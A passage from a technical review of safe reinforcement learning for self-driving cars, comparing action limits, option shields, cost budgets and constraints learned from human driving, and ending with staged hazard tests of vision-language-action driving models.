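| Clipped outside the network | 0 | 0.52 ± 0.20 s |
| Clipped in the last layer | 0 | 0.82 ± 0.49 s |
| ConstraintNet | 0 | 0.52 ± 0.16 s |

ConstraintNet learned fastest and most steadily, followed by clipping in the last layer and then clipping outside the network. Brosowsky attributes this order to the gradients. By the end of training, however, clipping outside the network performed as well as ConstraintNet and better than clipping in the last layer. With six controllers per method and such widely spread results, the difference between the two clipping methods could easily be due to chance. The safest conclusion is that all three methods beat the unconstrained policy, and that ConstraintNet mainly saves training time when there is a single command to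 limit.

The unconstrained policy crashed partly because its reward also penalised strong acceleration and jerky driving. When Brosowsky removed these comfort penalties, the crash rate during training fell to almost zero. With the limits in place, he could keep the penalties without any crashes.

The limits also prevented crashes when the policy drove badly. A ConstraintNet with 64 neurons per layer instead of 256 missed the two-second gap by 2.2 seconds on average but never crashed. This is the main attraction for safety engineers, because the argument for safety does not depend on how well the network has learned.

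### What the zero crash rate rests on

Brosowsky tested sixteen constrained set-ups, which varied in network size, noise level and reward. If every test episode ran its full length, they drove for 800 hours in total without a crash. That is still statistically compatible with one crash about every 270 hours, which is far too often for a real road. Any argument that the rate is lower must rest on the proof behind the limits, which holds only when its assumptions are met.

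His simulator satisfies the most important of them by always placing the lead vehicle beyond the RSS distance, both at the start of an episode and whenever a new lead vehicle appears. A new one appears about once every two minutes, as if another car had cut in or the old leader had changed lanes. Drivers on real motorways often cut in closer than the RSS distance.

Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 m/s and one cuts in 10 m ahead of the ego vehicle, where the safe distance is 18 m. If the car in front then brakes at 8 m/s², and the ego vehicle takes half a second to respond before braking at 7 m/s², they collide at a closing speed of almost 6 m/s. The limit would correctly require full braking throughout, but too late to prevent the collision. The simulator never creates this situation, so the zero crash rate does not indicate how often it would arise.

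The limit is based on the brakes reaching the requested force within half a second, but in the simulator they reach only about four-fifths of it in that time. The limit is still safe because the calculation also treats the car as accelerating at 3 m/s² for that whole half-second, when in fact it starts to slow down almost at once. This overestimates the stopping distance by more than the braking assumption underestimates it.

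De Cooman and colleagues' simulated motorway makes safe driving easier in other ways too. The other drivers follow fixed rules, and some use a lane-changing model designed to minimise the braking their lane changes cause. The simulated cars also go where their wheels point, so they cannot slide.

Their bound depends heavily on the assumed braking deceleration. In the 30 m example, wet tyres that can deliver only 5 m/s² lower the safe speed from 22.4 to 18.7 m/s. If the controller still assumes 8 m/s², the car travels at 22.4 m/s and the lead vehicle brakes to a stop, the car hits it at about 10 m/s, even with no reaction time.

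Neither experiment tests what happens when the controller's sensors miss a vehicle. In De Cooman and colleagues' design, the policy and the bounds use the same description of the traffic. If a stationary car is missing from that description, the speed bound rises and nothing prompts the policy to slow down. A shield that used its own radar might catch the error.

### What happens without the limits

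A policy trained with a limit that clips its actions may never learn to drive safely without it. The policy could request full acceleration in every state and let the limit set the actual speed. Its driving record would look the same as that of a policy that had learned to follow at a safe distance.

With stretching, the meaning of the network's output depends on the current bounds. An output of 1 means "the fastest speed that is safe here", which in the earlier example is 22.4 m/s at a gap of 30 m and 13.4 m/s at 10 m. If a fault replaced the changing bound with the fixed speed limit of 30 m/s, an output of 1 would command 30 m/s even at a gap of 10 m.

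Neither De Cooman and colleagues nor Brosowsky report a test with the bounds switched off after training. Such a test would be simple for clipping, and even without it, a developer could count how often the clip changes the policy's output. If the count barely falls during training, the limit is determining most of the car's actions near other vehicles and has to be as reliable as the brakes.

### When the way past is left or right

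De Cooman and colleagues' method allows only one interval of permitted values for each command. Suppose the car is in the middle lane, approaching a stopped vehicle that it can pass on either side. The safe positions across the road form two separate intervals, one on each side of the stopped vehicle. Any single interval that contains both also includes positions where the car would hit the vehicle.

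The paper's solution is to give the policy only the safe interval nearest to the car's current position. This is safe but crude, because if the nearest interval is in the left lane, the policy cannot move to the right, even if the left lane is full of lorries and the right lane is empty. The paper acknowledges this limitation and suggests multiple intervals as future work.

When an obstacle separates the safe positions into two intervals, ConstraintNet's average of the limits would fall between them, where the obstacle is, although Brosowsky sketches extensions for regions of this kind. Clipping could move the command to the nearest safe position, but the car would then go left for a target one centimetre left of centre and right for a target one centimetre right of it, so a small change in the network's output could make the car switch sides halfway.

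Separate limits for each command can also waste grip. If the tyres can deliver 8 m/s² in total, equal fixed limits on braking and sideways acceleration must be at most about 5.7 m/s² to stay inside the friction circle. The car then loses almost 30% of its straight-line braking to stay safe in the rare case where it reaches both limits at once. ConstraintNet could reduce this loss by using a polygon with more corners.

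One way around the left-or-right problem is to choose a manoeuvre first, because each manoeuvre can have its own interval. In *Learning to Drive Safely with Hybrid Options*, De Cooman and Suykens (2025) built motorway policies from options, which are manoeuvres that can last many time steps. Each option has a rule for when it may start, a policy that carries it out and a rule for when it ends. The options have built-in safety and comfort limits, and the main policy can select only those that the current state allows, which amounts to masking the others.

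De Cooman and Suykens let the policy make separate choices for speed and lane position, so that a quick change of speed does not have to wait for a slow lane change. The policy chooses from a list of manoeuvres, which can reuse existing functions such as cruise control. They found that hybrid policies, which combine discrete and continuous choices, performed best in varying traffic and beat policies that set speed and position directly. Because the car only makes manoeuvres on the list, its behaviour is easier to understand, but the designer has to think of every evasive manoeuvre in advance.

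A long manoeuvre that is safe at the start can become dangerous before it ends. If a car in the next lane is approaching from behind 10 m/s faster, the gap shrinks by 40 m during a four-second lane change. A safety check that covers only the first tenth of a second would miss this.

Ascari, Tamassia and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding*, estimate the probability that a whole option will finish safely. Written rules give the probability that each step is safe. The probability for the option is the product of these step probabilities, averaged over the ways the option might unfold. For example, an option of 20 steps, each 99% safe, has an 82% chance of finishing safely. A second network learns to estimate the option's probability from experience, so the method needs no model of how the surroundings will change.

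The shield then multiplies the policy's probability of choosing each option by the option's chance of finishing safely, and rescales the results to sum to one. This makes dangerous options less likely but does not always block them. Suppose a policy chooses one route 80% of the time, and that route has only a 10% chance of being safe, while the alternative is certainly safe. After reweighting, the policy still takes the dangerous route 29% of the time. A hard mask would block that route entirely if it required a chance of safety above 10%.

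Ascari and colleagues tested the shield in LogiCity, a simplified city on a grid, where a vehicle moves one cell at a time or stops. Each option takes the vehicle to the next junction in one of four directions. On the smaller map, the vehicle has a 30% chance at each step of repeating its last move instead of following the new command. A shield that checks only the next action classifies stopping beside a pedestrian as safe, although the vehicle may fail to stop. The option-level shield can keep the vehicle off that street.

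Over ten training runs on this map, the option-level shield that learned alongside the policy had 75% fewer safety violations than the one-step shield, and the version that had learned beforehand had 98% fewer. The 75% figure better reflects learning from scratch, because the other version gained its experience in a separate phase. On the larger map, the shield that learned alongside the policy had 83% fewer violations than a method that penalises violations to keep their expected number below a limit.

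The vehicles on this grid have no braking distance, the sensors make no errors, and the safety rules are assumed to be correct. One of those rules is that stopping is always safe, which is wrong for a car on a level crossing.

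## Constraints learned from penalties and from human driving

Every limit described so far comes from a formula for which a designer chose a braking rate, a response time and a worst case. Such formulas work well for following a car in one lane. They are harder to write for merging into dense traffic or crossing a busy junction, where a safe gap depends on how other drivers respond. A designer can instead learn the limit by penalising dangerous outcomes during training, or infer it from recordings of people who drive safely.

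### A budget for danger

Penalties usually enter training through a constrained Markov decision process, which keeps danger separate from reward. At each step $t$ the vehicle earns a reward $r_t$ and may incur a cost $c_t$, for example 1 for a collision and 0 otherwise. The aim is to find the policy $\pi$ that solves

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t c_t\Big] \le d .$$

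The budget $d$ is the average cost the designer will accept, and the discount factor $\gamma$, slightly below 1, makes later steps count for less.

Many algorithms enforce the budget by subtracting $\lambda$ points from the reward for each unit of cost, and adjust $\lambda$, known as a Lagrange multiplier, during training. Selvaraj, Vitale and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Autopilot*, explain that $\lambda$ rises while the policy violates the constraint, which gives safety priority over reward, and falls once the policy complies. The designer chooses how much danger to accept, and training looks for a value of $\lambda$ that keeps the policy within that limit.

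Suppose a car can merge patiently, which earns 8 points and never causes a crash, or push into any gap, which earns 10 points but causes a crash half the time. The limit is an average of 0.1 crashes per trip. With a penalty of 3 points per crash, pushing in is worth 8.5 points on average, so the policy always does it. With a penalty of 5, pushing in is worth 7.5, so the policy always waits. With a penalty of 4, the two options are worth the same. The highest average reward within the limit is 8.4 points before penalties, which the policy earns by pushing in on one trip in five and therefore crashing on one in ten on average.

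That solution is correct because the budget limits an average and does not forbid any action in any state. A policy can also use up the whole budget in one place. If one trip in ten passes a particular junction, the budget may allow the car to crash there every time.

Discounting loosens the limit further. With $\gamma$ = 0.99, a common value, a crash after 230 steps counts as less than 0.1. At ten steps a second, a car could crash on every trip and stay within the limit, as long as each crash came after the first 23 seconds.

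A budget of zero rules out crashes in theory, since costs are never negative and cannot cancel out. But a finite number of training trips cannot distinguish a crash rate of zero from one in a million. The penalty weight also never falls when the budget is zero, so the policy may eventually stop merging altogether.

### What the penalty measures

How the cost is defined determines whether the penalty depends on speed. Suppose a car incurs a cost of 1 for every time step it spends too close to a stationary obstacle. The table shows where the penalty starts under three definitions of "too close". The last column uses the half-second reaction time and 8 m/s² braking from the earlier stopping-distance example.

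| Speed | Fixed distance | Headway of 1.5 s | Stopping distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 m/s | 25 m | 7.5 m | 4 m |
| 15 m/s | 25 m | 22.5 m | 22 m |
| 30 m/s | 25 m | 45 m | 71 m |

The definitions nearly agree at 15 m/s, so a designer who tests only at city speed might not notice the difference. The fixed distance penalises a car travelling at 5 m/s when it is 20 m from the obstacle, even though it could stop in 4 m. It does not penalise a car 40 m from the obstacle at 30 m/s, which can no longer stop in time.

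A fixed-distance penalty can encourage speeding. A car approaching a parked van takes five seconds to cover the last 25 m at 5 m/s, but one second at 25 m/s. If the faster car then passes the van, it has accumulated a fifth of the slower car's penalty on the approach.

Selvaraj and colleagues base their cost on time headway, so the required gap grows in proportion to speed. (Their printed formula reverses the inequality and would penalise long headways, but the text describes a minimum.) A proportional gap suits car-following because the lead vehicle also needs distance to stop. The table shows that the gap is too short for stationary obstacles at high speed.

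If a policy is penalised only for collisions, speed matters only because faster cars crash more often. The policy has to crash to learn this, and it receives the same penalty for a bump at walking pace as for a collision at motorway speed.

### Estimating danger state by state

A safety critic is a neural network that estimates how much cost will follow if the vehicle takes action $a$ in state $s$ and then follows its policy:

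$$Q_c(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\big[c + \gamma\, Q_c(s',\pi(s'))\big],$$

where $s'$ is the next state. Training adjusts the network until its estimate for each step matches the observed cost plus its own estimate for the step after. A controller can then discard any action with an estimated danger above, say, 0.05. This applies the limit in every state instead of averaging it over trips.

The critic estimates how dangerous an action is under the current policy, even if the car could avoid the danger by driving differently. A car travelling at 15 m/s, 40 m from stopped traffic, has plenty of room to stop. But if an untrained policy never brakes, almost every drive from that state ends in a crash, and the critic rates every action there as dangerous. The critic may also rate a dangerous action as safe in states that the car has rarely visited.

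Reachability-constrained learning instead assumes that the car takes the best available actions from now on. It trains a network to approximate the value function from the section on reachable sets, which gives the smallest distance to a collision under those actions. Where the value is positive, the policy is trained to maximize reward while keeping the value from becoming negative. Where the value is already negative, the policy is trained to raise it. Since the value is a minimum over time and not a sum, a long stretch of safe driving can't make up for one collision. Like other learned approximations of this function, the network cannot guarantee safety near the boundary.

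### Long- and short-term constraints

In *Long and Short-Term Constraints Driven Safe Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving*, Hu, Chen and colleagues (2024) combine a budget for the whole trip with a check on the next few states. They trained their policy in MetaDrive, a driving simulator that assembles random roads from curves, ramps, roundabouts and junctions. Each collision or lane departure counts as 1 against the budget. The reward is based on distance and speed and has no term for collisions, so only the constraints discourage hitting another car.

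For the short-term check, a second network looks at five-step stretches of driving. It learns to output a positive number if any state in the stretch breaks written rules on speed, time to collision or heading. Speed therefore enters through these rules and not through the cost. The policy maximises

$$J - \lambda_l (C - b) - \lambda_s B,$$

where $J$ is the expected reward, $C$ the expected cost, $b$ the budget and $B$ the output of the second network. Each constraint has its own multiplier.

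Despite its name, the short-term constraint is another penalty, which training applies after the car has carried out the action. If each of the five steps lasts a tenth of a second, a car at the simulation's top speed of 80 km/h covers 11 m in that time, but it needs 31 m to brake to a stop at 8 m/s², so any earlier warning has to come from the rule on time to collision.

Hu and colleagues trained their method on 20 road maps and tested it on 20 new ones. They compared it with several other methods, including the standard reinforcement learning algorithms PPO and TRPO.

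| Method | How it treats danger | Trips that reached the destination | Violations per trip |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | ignores it | 71% | 15.25 |
| PPO with a multiplier | price on average cost | 63% | 2.56 |
| TRPO with a multiplier | price on average cost | 27% | 1.57 |
| Recovery RL | hands over to a recovery policy when danger is high | 78% | 14.18 |
| Feasible actor-critic | separate price for each state | 68% | 3.29 |
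| Exact penalty optimisation | one fixed price for all states | 73% | 4.29 |
| Long- and short-term constraints | two prices | 91% | 1.31 |

The new method's main advantage is that the car completes more of its trips. TRPO kept its violations low but failed to complete almost three-quarters of its trips. The new method had only 0.26 fewer violations per trip than TRPO, and each method's violations per trip vary by about 1 between groups of test runs.

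A controller can reach its destination without driving safely. In a separate test, PPO completed all 50 sharp left turns but averaged 3.7 violations per turn. Even the best method in the table averages more than one violation per trip. However, the roads were unusually hazardous, with an 80% chance of an accident scene on each section.

Recovery RL uses a safety critic to decide when its recovery policy takes over, but it had almost as many violations as PPO. Hu and colleagues explain that the recovery policy controls the car only in hazardous states, where it struggles to learn. This is weak evidence against safety critics in general, because the comparison covers one implementation on one set of roads.

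Exact penalty optimisation had fewer violations per trip than the new method at roundabouts (0.60 against 0.88) and intersections (0.46 against 0.64). Hu and colleagues attribute this to their car's caution, because other vehicles collided with it while it waited to give way. A cost that treats every collision alike gives the policy a reason to avoid standing still in front of approaching traffic, but the short-term rules do not cover that danger.

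### Limits that change with the traffic

A limit learned in light traffic may also be wrong in heavy traffic. *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning under Nonstationarity via Adaptive Safety Constraints* (Tomashevskiy, 2026) addresses this weakness with LILAC+, a method that adds a safety layer to a learned policy. A simulated car has to merge onto a motorway while traffic density, other drivers' aggressiveness and sensor noise change. LILAC+ uses these three conditions, called the "context", to set limits on the gap ahead, the gap for merging, the time to collision and the closing speed.

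It also predicts the next contexts from how often one has followed another, so it can tighten the limits before traffic gets denser. If the predicted change is faster than any the layer has recently handled without its emergency fallback, the limits tighten further.

LILAC+ also converts the budget for the whole trip into a threshold for the next action:

$$\tau = \frac{B}{N} \cdot \frac{1}{1 + \alpha R + \beta \max(0, \rho - 1)}.$$

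Here $B$ is the remaining budget, $N$ the number of steps left, $R$ the predicted risk, and $\rho$ the predicted speed of change divided by the speed the layer can handle. The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ weight $R$ and $\rho$. With a budget of 10 and 100 steps left, the threshold is 0.1 in calm traffic and 0.05 when $\alpha R = 1$. The layer replaces any action whose expected cost exceeds the threshold.

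This solves the problem of the car that crashes on every tenth trip, but only if the penalty is graded. If a violation has a penalty of 1 and everything else has a penalty of 0, thresholds of 0.1 and 0.05 forbid the same actions. If the car exceeds its penalty budget, the threshold becomes negative and no action qualifies, so the fallback has to control the car for the rest of the trip.

Tomashevskiy compared LILAC+ with an unconstrained policy and a policy with fixed limits under strong changes of context, averaging the results over 30 runs.

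| Policy | Time steps with a violation | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained | 165.10 | 177.56 |
| Fixed limits | 4.76 | 119.48 |
| LILAC+ | 1.55 | 109.70 |

Fixed limits alone removed 97% of violations. Adapting the limits, as LILAC+ does, removed two-thirds of the rest but lowered the reward by another 8%. The policy with fixed limits kept more clearance on average, so LILAC+ was not simply more cautious everywhere.

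Adaptation was easy in the test because LILAC+ read the context settings directly from the simulator. A real car would have to estimate them from observed behaviour, and if it misclassified aggressive drivers as patient, it would relax its limits when they should stay strict. Tomashevskiy also acknowledges that the method still needs testing against stronger safe-learning methods and on other tasks.

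### Inferring a limit from what drivers give up

All these methods need someone to define the cost. Inverse constrained reinforcement learning tries to infer the cost from good driving by finding the constraint that explains why drivers forgo reward. Chou, Berenson and Ozay (2018) reason in *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations* that if a driver took the best safe path, any path that would have served the driver's aims better must break some rule that the observer doesn't know.

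Suppose drivers approaching a stationary queue want only to save time, but none of them takes the fastest approach. That approach passes through three states: 15 m/s at 40 m from the queue, 15 m/s at 20 m, and 10 m/s at 10 m. Other drivers have passed safely through the first and last states, so the middle one must be forbidden. If nobody had passed through the last state either, an observer would know only that at least one of the last two was forbidden. Chou and colleagues solve many such inference problems together on a grid of states. Their method identifies only part of the forbidden region with certainty, because several possible regions often fit the demonstrations.

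The learned constraint also depends on the reward that the method assumes drivers are maximizing. A car at 15 m/s can stop in 14 m by braking at 8 m/s², so being 20 m from a stationary queue is not yet dangerous if the controller brakes without delay. Drivers avoid that state because hard braking is unpleasant. If the assumed reward leaves out comfort, the method wrongly classifies the state as unsafe.

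Kim, Swamy and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations*, turn the reasoning into a training loop for neural networks. A policy learns to collect as much reward as possible under a first guess at the constraint. The algorithm then searches for the constraint $c$ with the largest value of

$$J(\pi, c) - J(\pi_E, c),$$

which is the policy's expected cost minus the expert's. In practice this penalises whatever the policy gained from and the expert avoided. The policy trains again under the new constraint, and the loop repeats. If the true constraint is among the candidates, enough rounds produce a policy that earns at least as much as the expert and is almost as safe on average.

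*How To Not Drive* (Rezaee and Yadmellat, 2021) applied a similar loop to the US 101 motorway recordings in NGSIM, a dataset of real traffic. For each recorded moment, a planner chose the best of 91 candidate paths. A network trained on the human driving then estimated how likely a person would be to drive that way. The algorithm labelled unlikely motions as forbidden and the human ones as permitted, and trained a classifier to tell them apart. With the learned constraint, the planner collided or left the road in fewer than 1% of cases.

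This rate would still be very high for real driving, and the tests were simplified. The other vehicles repeated their recorded movements whatever the planned car did, so none of them braked for it or made room. The classifier's view also reached only 32 m ahead, which is enough to stop from 15 m/s but less than half of the 71 m needed at 30 m/s.

### Learning without knowing the driver's aims

*Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards* (Lindner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) presents CoCoRL, a method that learns constraints without having to guess what drivers want. It describes each demonstrated policy by averages of features such as speed and position, and assumes that every cost is a weighted sum of those features.

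For example, driver A spends 10% of the time above a certain speed and 2% close to other vehicles. For driver B the figures are 0% and 8%. Both are safe, whatever the limits are. A policy halfway between them, with 5% and 5%, has a cost halfway between theirs, so it must be safe too. Nothing follows about a policy with 10% and 8%. For $k$ demonstrated policies $\pi_i$ with average features $f(\pi_i)$, the safe set is

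$$S = \Big\{\pi : f(\pi) = \sum_{i=1}^{k} w_i f(\pi_i),\; w_i \ge 0,\; \sum_{i=1}^{k} w_i = 1\Big\}.$$

Lindner and colleagues prove that every policy in this set is safe, and that no larger set is certain to be safe without further assumptions. "Safe" again means within a budget on average, so if the demonstrators crash on one trip in ten, the learned policy may too.

A reward function alone can't always replace a constraint. The best policy under a budget may have to alternate between behaviours, as when a car pushes in on one trip in five. But every reward function has a best policy that never alternates, and in some cases that policy is unsafe.

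Lindner and colleagues tested CoCoRL at a simulated four-way intersection, using computer-generated demonstrations that all followed the same limits. In one test, it learned from left and right turns and then had to drive straight on. In another, it learned among very defensive drivers and then had to cross among very aggressive ones. Its policies stayed safe in both tests and earned high rewards after about 200 demonstrations. When the safe set was small, the search sometimes found no policy inside it, and the car defaulted to standing still before the intersection, which earned no reward but counted as safe.

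Inverse reinforcement learning, which models the demonstrations with a reward alone, produced policies that usually avoided crashes but violated speed limits and safe distances when these conflicted with the reward. An idealised form of imitation did better than CoCoRL on familiar tasks because it used the demonstrators' own policies. It did much worse when the car had to go straight on, and it was unsafe among aggressive drivers.

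Kim and colleagues object that CoCoRL treats everything it has not seen as unsafe and can only recombine earlier behaviour, so it may perform very badly on a new task. The intersection example does not settle whether they are right, because driving straight on needs much the same speeds and distances as turning. A car that had learned only from motorway driving might find no permitted way through a car park.

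### Rules from German motorways

To get rules that a person can read, Baert, Leroux and Simoens (2023), in *Learning Safety Constraints From Demonstration Using One-Class Decision Trees*, fit a one-class decision tree to highD, a dataset of vehicle movements recorded on German motorways. The tree draws boxes around the observed combinations of speed, gaps and road position, and anything outside the boxes counts as a violation with a cost of 1. They then train a policy under a limit on that cost.

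In the printed example, the rules include these limits (in metres and metres per second):

- forward speed between 20.67 and 47.47
- sideways speed between −0.95 and 0.96
- at least 18.83 to the vehicle ahead in the same lane
- at least 18.83 to the vehicle behind in the same lane.

The gap limit is the same at every speed, so it gives a time headway of 0.91 seconds at 20.67 m/s but only 0.40 seconds at 47.47 m/s. For two vehicles at the higher speed, RSS with the values used earlier would require a gap of about 177 m. Other rules in the tree raise the minimum gap to 26–30 m in some situations, depending on the lane and surrounding vehicles but not on the car's speed.

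The minimum speed of 74 km/h is reasonable on a free-flowing motorway but dangerous in a traffic jam. A car that stops correctly 20 m behind a queue breaks the rule at every step until the queue moves. Similarly, when another driver comes too close from behind, the ego vehicle violates the limit on the gap behind it and can reduce the violation only by speeding up or changing lanes.

Baert and colleagues themselves question another rule, which pushes the car towards the left lane when that lane is clear, even though German drivers have to keep right where they can. The tree was learned from where people drove, and many of them were overtaking.

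Despite these faults, the policies trained with learned rules collided and left the road less often than either an ordinary reinforcement learning policy or one with hand-designed penalties for both errors. The team averaged the results over ten training runs, using up to 3,000 motorway scenarios. The comparison shows that the rules help in traffic like that in the recordings, but it does not test them in a traffic jam.

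The method also lacks the guarantee that Lindner and colleagues proved for CoCoRL. That proof requires a convex set, meaning one that contains every straight line between two of its points. Joining several boxes generally does not produce a convex set, although Baert and colleagues state that it does. In their illustration, two boxes form an L around a forbidden area, and a straight line between the ends of the L passes through that area.

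### When a learned constraint carries over

A constraint is much more useful if it also holds for tasks that nobody demonstrated. Kim and colleagues show why demonstrations of one task are usually not enough to learn such a constraint. If all the demonstrators turn right at a junction, the simplest rule that fits their behavior forbids every other direction. The learned constraint then forbids everything the demonstrators did not do, even if it is safe.

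Demonstrations provably identify the constraint exactly if there are as many distinct expert policies as combinations of state and action. Each expert must also be optimal, and the constraint must have stopped each one from achieving a higher reward. For a grid of 50 speeds, 50 distances and three actions, that means 7,500 experts.

A weaker, more practical condition is that the old and new tasks come from the same distribution and that there are enough of them. A policy trained under the learned constraint will then be nearly as safe as the experts on average over new tasks. The experts don't have to show where the limit is in states that no task gives the car a reason to visit. But the dynamics and the safety rules must stay the same, so the result does not cover a constraint learned on dry roads and used in the rain.

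Kim and colleagues tested this with a simulated four-legged robot in a maze. The robot could walk through the walls but was penalized for it, and the algorithm had to infer where the walls were from expert routes. Given routes to only one goal, it inferred extra walls that would have blocked more than half of the ten tasks. Learning ten separate constraints and combining them also failed. The algorithm approximately recovered the maze when it learned one constraint from all ten tasks together.

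Baert and colleagues found the same dependence on the task in simple simulated robots. A robot trained to reach a goal earned a reward of 13.9 with constraints learned from that task. With constraints learned from a box-pushing task, it broke the true limits much less often but earned only 0.5. Constraints learned from reaching goals were too lenient for pushing boxes. For driving, this suggests collecting demonstrations of many manoeuvres on the same roads, not just more hours of one manoeuvre.

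### Unsafe or only unusual

People rarely drive near the physical limit, so recordings contain few examples of states just inside it. Short times to collision, for example, were too rare for Dikilitaş and Sayar to assess. A state that never appears in such data may be unsafe, or merely uncomfortable, illegal or pointless.

The difference matters most in an emergency. Drivers rarely brake at 8 m/s² in ordinary traffic because they seldom need to. A method that forbids unlikely motions, such as Rezaee and Yadmellat's, could therefore rule out the one action that would prevent a collision. The car would then be no better off than under the fixed 3 m/s² braking cap described at the start.

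Baert and colleagues try to separate the two cases by checking how often the learning policy breaks each rule during training. If it almost never breaks a rule, the rule probably describes states that offer no reward, and they delete it. If it often breaks a rule to gain reward, the experts probably had a reason to hold back. This method removes many pointless rules but keeps those that forbid useful and harmless actions, including the minimum speed of 74 km/h.

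Inference can also mistake a dangerous habit for a permitted one, and this error is harder to detect because the habit looks safe until something goes wrong. A driver who follows half a second behind another car comes to no harm as long as the car ahead never brakes hard. If it brakes hard on average once in every 100 hours of following, ten hours of recordings have about a 90% chance of containing no hard braking. In that case, the inference treats the short gap as permitted.

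Selvaraj and colleagues sorted the highD drivers by style, defining aggressive drivers as those who aim for a headway of one second or less, compared with about 1.5 seconds for normal drivers and 1.8 or more for conservative ones. They note that an earlier controller trained on driving data from Shanghai copied aggressive behaviour without accounting for safety.

Their own controller is rewarded according to how closely its acceleration matches that of a human driver with the chosen style, while its cost comes from a minimum headway set by the designers. Recordings of human driving therefore influence the car's style, but tailgating in those recordings cannot reduce the minimum headway.

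## Controlled tests of braking and hazard response

Recordings of ordinary traffic contain few emergencies, so testers stage them. They choose a speed, put an obstacle at a chosen distance and see what the whole driving system does. They can repeat the same emergency with different systems and calculate beforehand whether a good system could avoid the collision.

### Inserting a hazard into a real scene

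In *ReactBench-AD*, Theodoridis, Mohandas and colleagues (2026) tested six large neural networks that use camera images to plan a car's path for the next few seconds. Alpamayo 1.5, Alpamayo 2, AutoVLA and ReCogDrive are vision-language-action models, which build on networks trained to interpret images and text. DriveWAM and SimWAM are world-action models, which build on networks trained to generate video. Developers hope this broad training will help a car in situations missing from its driving data.

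The team took camera images from real drives at 5 to 40 km/h and looked up where the car's front bumper was 0.5, 1, 1.5 or 2 seconds later. At that spot, it drew a stationary car, a standing pedestrian or a pedestrian crossing at 1.4 m/s, and changed nothing else. A car that continued as recorded would hit the object after that many seconds.

Each model planned once with the object in view and once without it, and the team checked both plans against the object. The plan made without the object shows what happens if the model does not respond to the hazard, so the difference between the two results measures the model's response. A plan counted as safe if the car caused no collision within four seconds and, where a map was available, stayed on the road.

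The table gives the percentage-point rise in safe plans when the object was two seconds away. The Alpamayo results come from 1,045 scenes in NVIDIA's PhysicalAI-Autonomous-Vehicles dataset, and the others from 3,228 scenes in the NAVSIM dataset, so each model was tested on the kind of images it had trained on.

| Model | Crossing pedestrian | Standing pedestrian | Stationary car |
|---|---|---|---|
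| Alpamayo 1.5 | 35.1 | 35.7 | 25.7 |
| Alpamayo 2 | 34.1 | 15.9 | 25.2 |
| AutoVLA | 0.9 | 1.0 | 3.3 |
| ReCogDrive | 0.4 | 0.4 | 1.9 |
| DriveWAM | 0.1 | 2.1 | 5.6 |
| SimWAM | 0.2 | 0.7 | 2.3 |

A car travelling at a steady 40 km/h, two seconds from a hazard, could stop in time by braking at 2.8 m/s², well below the 5 m/s² that Kovaceva and colleagues treat as comfortable. Yet 62% of the plans were unsafe even in the best case, which was Alpamayo 1.5 with a standing pedestrian.

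Some models hardly reacted. In 35% of the scenes with a crossing pedestrian, AutoVLA's two plans differed by less than 5 cm on average. The figure was 61% with the side cameras listed in AutoVLA's published description, which differ from those in its released code. When the four models tested only on NAVSIM failed to avoid a collision, they reduced the speed at contact by less than 2 km/h on average, while Alpamayo 1.5 reduced it by up to 10 km/h.

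### Collisions that braking could not prevent

Theodoridis and colleagues counted a collision as unavoidable if no constant braking rate up to 8 m/s² along the car's recorded path would have prevented it. Unavoidable collisions occurred only with objects 0.5 seconds away, making up 22% of those samples in NAVSIM and 28% in the NVIDIA data.

Under the earlier stopping-distance formula, a car braking at 8 m/s² can stop in time from at most 29 km/h if the object is half a second away, and from at most 58 km/h if it is one second away. No car in the test travelled faster than 40 km/h.

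Unless testers count unavoidable collisions separately, a score combines driving errors with collisions that no driver could have prevented. In the NVIDIA scenes, 31% of the collisions with a standing pedestrian half a second away were unavoidable, so a perfect emergency brake would have scored only 69%. Alpamayo 1.5 produced a safe plan in 0.2% of all these scenes and in 0.3% of the avoidable ones. Excluding the unavoidable cases therefore barely changes this model's score, but it would raise a good model's score considerably.

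Unavoidable collisions need a separate score based on impact speed. A car travelling at 40 km/h with an object 5.6 m ahead can't stop in time, but full braking at 8 m/s² lowers the impact speed to 21 km/h. A test that counts only collisions would score this the same as not braking at all.

The definition also allows no reaction time, so it treats some obstacles as avoidable when they are not. A system that needs half a second to respond cannot avoid a stationary object half a second away, or one a full second away at speeds above 29 km/h.

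### Seeing the hazard and driving on

The two Alpamayo models write a short explanation before they plan. For the vast majority of inserted pedestrians, the explanation changed to an instruction to slow down or stop, but the planned path usually did not include hard enough braking. When the team replaced Alpamayo 1.5's explanation with an order to stop immediately, the share of plans without a collision rose by 7 to 15 percentage points, but more than half of the plans still ended in a collision.

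Alpamayo 1.5 described stationary cars as stationary in only 33% of cases and Alpamayo 2 in 24%, perhaps because the vehicles ahead in their training data were usually moving.

Better ordinary driving did not bring better reactions. ReCogDrive's developers released a version after each of its three training stages, and its score for ordinary driving rose from 84.1 to 86.5 and then 90.8. Over the same stages, its gain in safe plans for a stationary car two seconds away fell from 10.4 to 4.9 and then 3.3 percentage points, at speeds below 20 km/h. (The first two versions also use different components to produce the path, which may explain part of the first drop.)

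The drawn objects are not fully realistic, so the models might have treated them as image flaws. Two checks make this unlikely to be the main cause. In the first, a standard object detector found 99.3% of the drawn objects. The second used 308 unaltered images of a real stationary vehicle 5 to 14 m ahead and changed only the speed and past motion supplied to the model. With 1.5 seconds left, braking at 3 m/s² would have been enough, but at most 1% of the plans from ReCogDrive, DriveWAM and SimWAM were safe.

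Theodoridis and colleagues then retrained the part of ReCogDrive that produces the path, starting from its second version. For each hazard they supplied a target path with constant braking at

$$a = \min\left\{\frac{v^2}{2d},\; 8 \text{ m/s}^2\right\},$$

where $d$ is the distance to a point one metre before the object. At 10 m/s with an object 10 m ahead, the target is 5.6 m/s². The team added as many scenes with the same objects 4 m to the side of the path, so that the model would not learn to brake for anything drawn into the picture.

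Averaged over all distances, the gain in safe plans rose from 0.5 to 41.4 percentage points, and the score for ordinary driving fell only from 86.2 to 86.0. Reinforcement learning would probably not have taught the model this, because when the team sampled 32 plans for each of 300 hazardous scenes, only 1.3% of the scenes yielded a safe plan that it would have encouraged.

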